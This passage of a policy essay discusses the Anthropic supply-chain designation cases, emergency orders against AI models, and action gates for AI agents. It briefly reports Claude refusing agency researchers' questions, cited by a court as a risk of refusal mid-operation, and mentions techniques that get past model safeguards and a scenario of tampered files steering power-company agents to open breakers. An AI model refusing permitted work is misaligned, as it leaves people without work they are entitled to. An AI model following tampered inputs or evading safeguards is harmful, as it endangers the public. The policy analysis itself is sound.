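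On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers interference by "any person" and, the majority held, requires no hostile intent. The court agreed that the department had skipped a required notice procedure but treated this as a harmless error.

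The majority also found that the department reasonably feared a refusal in the middle of an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. The California judge had described what appears to be the same incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

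On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the second designation stands, and the California court's injunction blocks the first.

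Anthropic's two limits were only terms in a contract. The dispute was over who had the right to refuse a use of the model, and nobody had built a way to enforce a refusal. The California court found that Anthropic could not enforce the limits technically and could not directly see how the department used the model. If an officer had told Claude to select targets without human approval, no gate run by Anthropic would have stopped the command.

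Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. This is a good argument against giving a supplier a veto over each action, because a commander shouldn't have to find out during a battle how a company interprets its own terms. It is a weaker argument against limits that both sides know before they sign, since the department can buy from someone else.

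If the supplier doesn't control the block, the department could. But then the people who want the action would also control whether it is blocked. An electricity company has the same conflict of interest, but with much lower stakes.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress ban AI from certain sensitive functions, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, until it approves a particular system by law. He points out that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they can refuse unlawful orders, and that an obedient AI system would remove this restraint.

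Congress should probably set the forbidden actions, the department should run the gate, and inspectors who don't answer to the department should try to get around it. But the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that, after the Washington ruling, the government could use a tool designed for hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in its way. Those might include a company that sold the military an agent with a built-in gate. A law that requires gates in military systems should therefore bar the government from excluding a supplier for complying with it.

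### The two routes compared

The right-hand column describes what a well-designed regulator can offer, and not every regulator does.

| | Security powers in 2026 | Ordinary regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The June order took effect on the evening it arrived | The SEC took almost ten months to adopt its rule, but many regulators can issue emergency orders |
| Intelligence | The NSA runs the classified tests | The regulator depends on what security agencies share |
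| Published rules | The review framework was still secret in October | The regulator publishes a draft, takes comments and gives reasons |
| Independent review | Two courts reached opposite results after 171 and 200 days | Courts review written decisions, usually with less deference to secret judgments |
| Reach abroad | Officials can cut off foreign users of American models | The regulator mostly reaches companies and equipment at home |
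| Remedy for error | Anthropic negotiated its way out of the June order | A company can appeal against a reasoned decision |

The best reason to want security powers is that some threats must be stopped within hours. Suppose the NSA learns at 10 p.m. that a foreign group has altered the repair files at 40 power companies so that the companies' AI agents will open the wrong breakers at 3 a.m. A public notice would warn the attackers. A security official could privately order the gates at all 40 companies to refuse all planned switching by agents until morning, while technicians and protective relays carried on as usual. An ordinary regulator might not have the information, the staff on duty or the legal power to do this in five hours.

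Such cases are probably rare. A gate normally applies rules written months earlier, so officials don't have to act quickly. Ordinary regulators can also act within days when they have emergency powers. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, without treating it as a matter of national security.

Access to classified information is an advantage, but intelligence agencies can share a warning without taking charge of the regulator. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies voluntarily work together to find and fix software flaws. An energy regulator with a few security-cleared staff could receive warnings in a similar way. The June order apparently began with a private company's report rather than an intelligence finding. Rasser objects that "private, unvalidated corporate claims"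 decided what happened to the public.

Supporters might also want a single official whom everyone can call and Congress can hold responsible. Such an official would be useful in the 3 a.m. case, but security powers don't guarantee one. The executive order puts three departments in charge of reviewing models and has them consult several other officials. In June, for example, Amazon went to the Treasury, but the order came from Commerce.

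### What secrecy and discretion cost

A company can't comply with a rule it has never seen. Anthropic had given the government early access to its model and still received the June order three days after release. Similarly, an electricity company could build a gate, pass an inspection and then learn that a secret list included a command it used every day.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments, which would leave independent researchers with less to check. The Congressional Research Service says that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems may attract attackers, as a common gate would.

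Officials can also use broad powers against companies they dislike. The California judge found that they had done so in the supply-chain case. Rasser says an observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity was also behind the June order, though he doesn't base his argument on that suspicion.

Power over single actions could be easier to abuse than power over whole models. When Fable went offline, its users noticed at once and the press reported it. If an official secretly set a bank's gate to hold one charity's payments, the charity might think for weeks that the bank had a technical fault.

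Appeals are slow compared with how quickly the harm happens. Anthropic got a temporary injunction from the California court 17 days after it sued, which is quick for a court, but the June shutdown lasted only 18 days. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" and did not want to manage military purchasing during a war. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least set deadlines for appeals, though a company would have to comply while it appealed.

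These powers would also have drawbacks for allies. One question in the analysis on Mondaq is whether foreign businesses can rely on American AI if Washington can remove it without warning. A Canadian hospital worried about losing access might choose a less capable model or a Chinese one. Rasser wants allied governments to recognise each other's security reviews, which would give the Canadian government a part in the decision.

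National security powers also have limited reach abroad. The June order could block foreigners from using an American model, but it couldn't stop them from using the Chinese model that did the same thing in Anthropic's test.

### Whether a block can be censorship

In American law, a prior restraint is a government order that blocks expression before it happens. Courts are far more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment afterwards. Nobody knows yet how courts would apply the concept to AI agents.

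Civil liberties groups supported Anthropic in both courts. In California, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others. But Anthropic alleged that the government had retaliated for things the company had already said, so the rulings don't settle whether blocking a model, or an agent's action, is censorship.

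Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who joined a brief for Anthropic, is looking for cases that could establish making, distributing and using advanced AI as protected expression, according to a post that thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. He is planning for future lawsuits, and judges may reject the claim.

Whether a mandatory pre-execution control restricts speech probably depends on the action. A command to open breaker 12 expresses nothing, so a rule against it is ordinary safety regulation. An agent that posts its user's article is publishing that person's speech, and a law that made it wait for official approval would look very much like a prior restraint.

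In the hard cases, the same action both provides useful information and makes an attack easier. Suppose a security researcher's agent publishes an account of a flaw in the software that controls breakers, with a short program that demonstrates it. Engineers need the account to fix the flaw, but an attacker could run the program. Security officials would be tempted to put such publications on the list of high-risk actions. An energy regulator would have less reason to, because it regulates the breakers rather than what people publish about them.

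It also matters who wrote the rule. A company that stops its own agent from posting is making a private choice, but if the law imposes the same rule as part of its basic policy, the government is blocking the post.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court set conditions for systems that require permission to speak. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period and go to court to justify a ban, and the court must rule promptly. The June order met none of these conditions. Whether it had to depends on whether access to a model counts as expression, which is unsettled.

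A drafter can avoid most of the problem by keeping publications off the list, as the short list suggested earlier does. That list's limit on payments should still depend on the amount, because a limit based on the recipient could stop donations to the government's critics.

Research can suffer even when no rule restricts speech. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models, and the filter that helped end the order now interrupts more harmless coding work than before.

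### Limits that might make security powers safer

De Mooy's proposals are mostly about reviewing models, but several would work for actions too. One is to publish the threshold and keep the test secret. The United States did this for decades with its encryption export rules. It published the key length that triggered a review and kept officials' methods of assessment classified. This would be even easier for actions. A law could openly require a check on any command that cuts off 500 homes, while the NSA kept secret which signs of an attack the check uses. The company would know what to build but couldn't tell whether the secret part worked well, so someone with a security clearance would have to test it.

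Published criteria might also have changed the result in June. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The scale covers how much ability a technique adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same work. But a model's seller shouldn't be the only one to score techniques that get past its safeguards.

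Graduated measures would have helped more. De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay, or a restriction under a named law. In June the government could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model for the two weeks in which the company built the new filter. Anthropic already handles blocked requests this way. Some risk would have remained, but other users would have kept the model. Officials would also have to choose steps that the company can carry out, unlike the ban that applied only to foreign users.

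O'Keefe's proposal for congressional approval suits serious decisions about the government's own AI that can be made slowly. The president would submit a detailed proposal naming the system, its safeguards, its users and its permitted purposes. Congress could then attach reporting duties or an expiry date, and could specify which later changes needed a new vote. Domestic surveillance, one of the two uses at issue in the Anthropic dispute, would be a good candidate. O'Keefe concedes that a gridlocked Congress might handle this badly, and he wants it to have its own AI experts. The process is too slow for urgent decisions. Congress would also be approving a system rather than each of its actions, so a gate would still have to hold the system to its approved purposes.

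An emergency order should expire quickly. For model reviews, De Mooy wants a time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. An order to the 40 power companies could similarly lapse after 72 hours, though any commands the gates had held would still have to pass the ordinary check. Officials might renew the order repeatedly, so each renewal should require new evidence and appear in a public count, even if the details stay secret.

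Fast judicial review is the most important of these limits because it is the only one that lets a company challenge a particular order while it still matters. A hearing within three days would have come early in the June shutdown. The judge would need to see the classified evidence, and the order would have to stay in force until then, because lifting it too soon could allow an attack.

Speed alone wouldn't be enough, because the appeals court in Washington read unclear wording in the government's favour and excused the missing notice. Congress would have to define the emergency narrowly, require the government to prove that it exists, and make an order lapse if officials don't give the company their reasons by a set deadline. Agents at the 40 power companies might then lose up to three days of planned switching before a judge looked at the evidence, and technicians could do the urgent repairs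 by hand.
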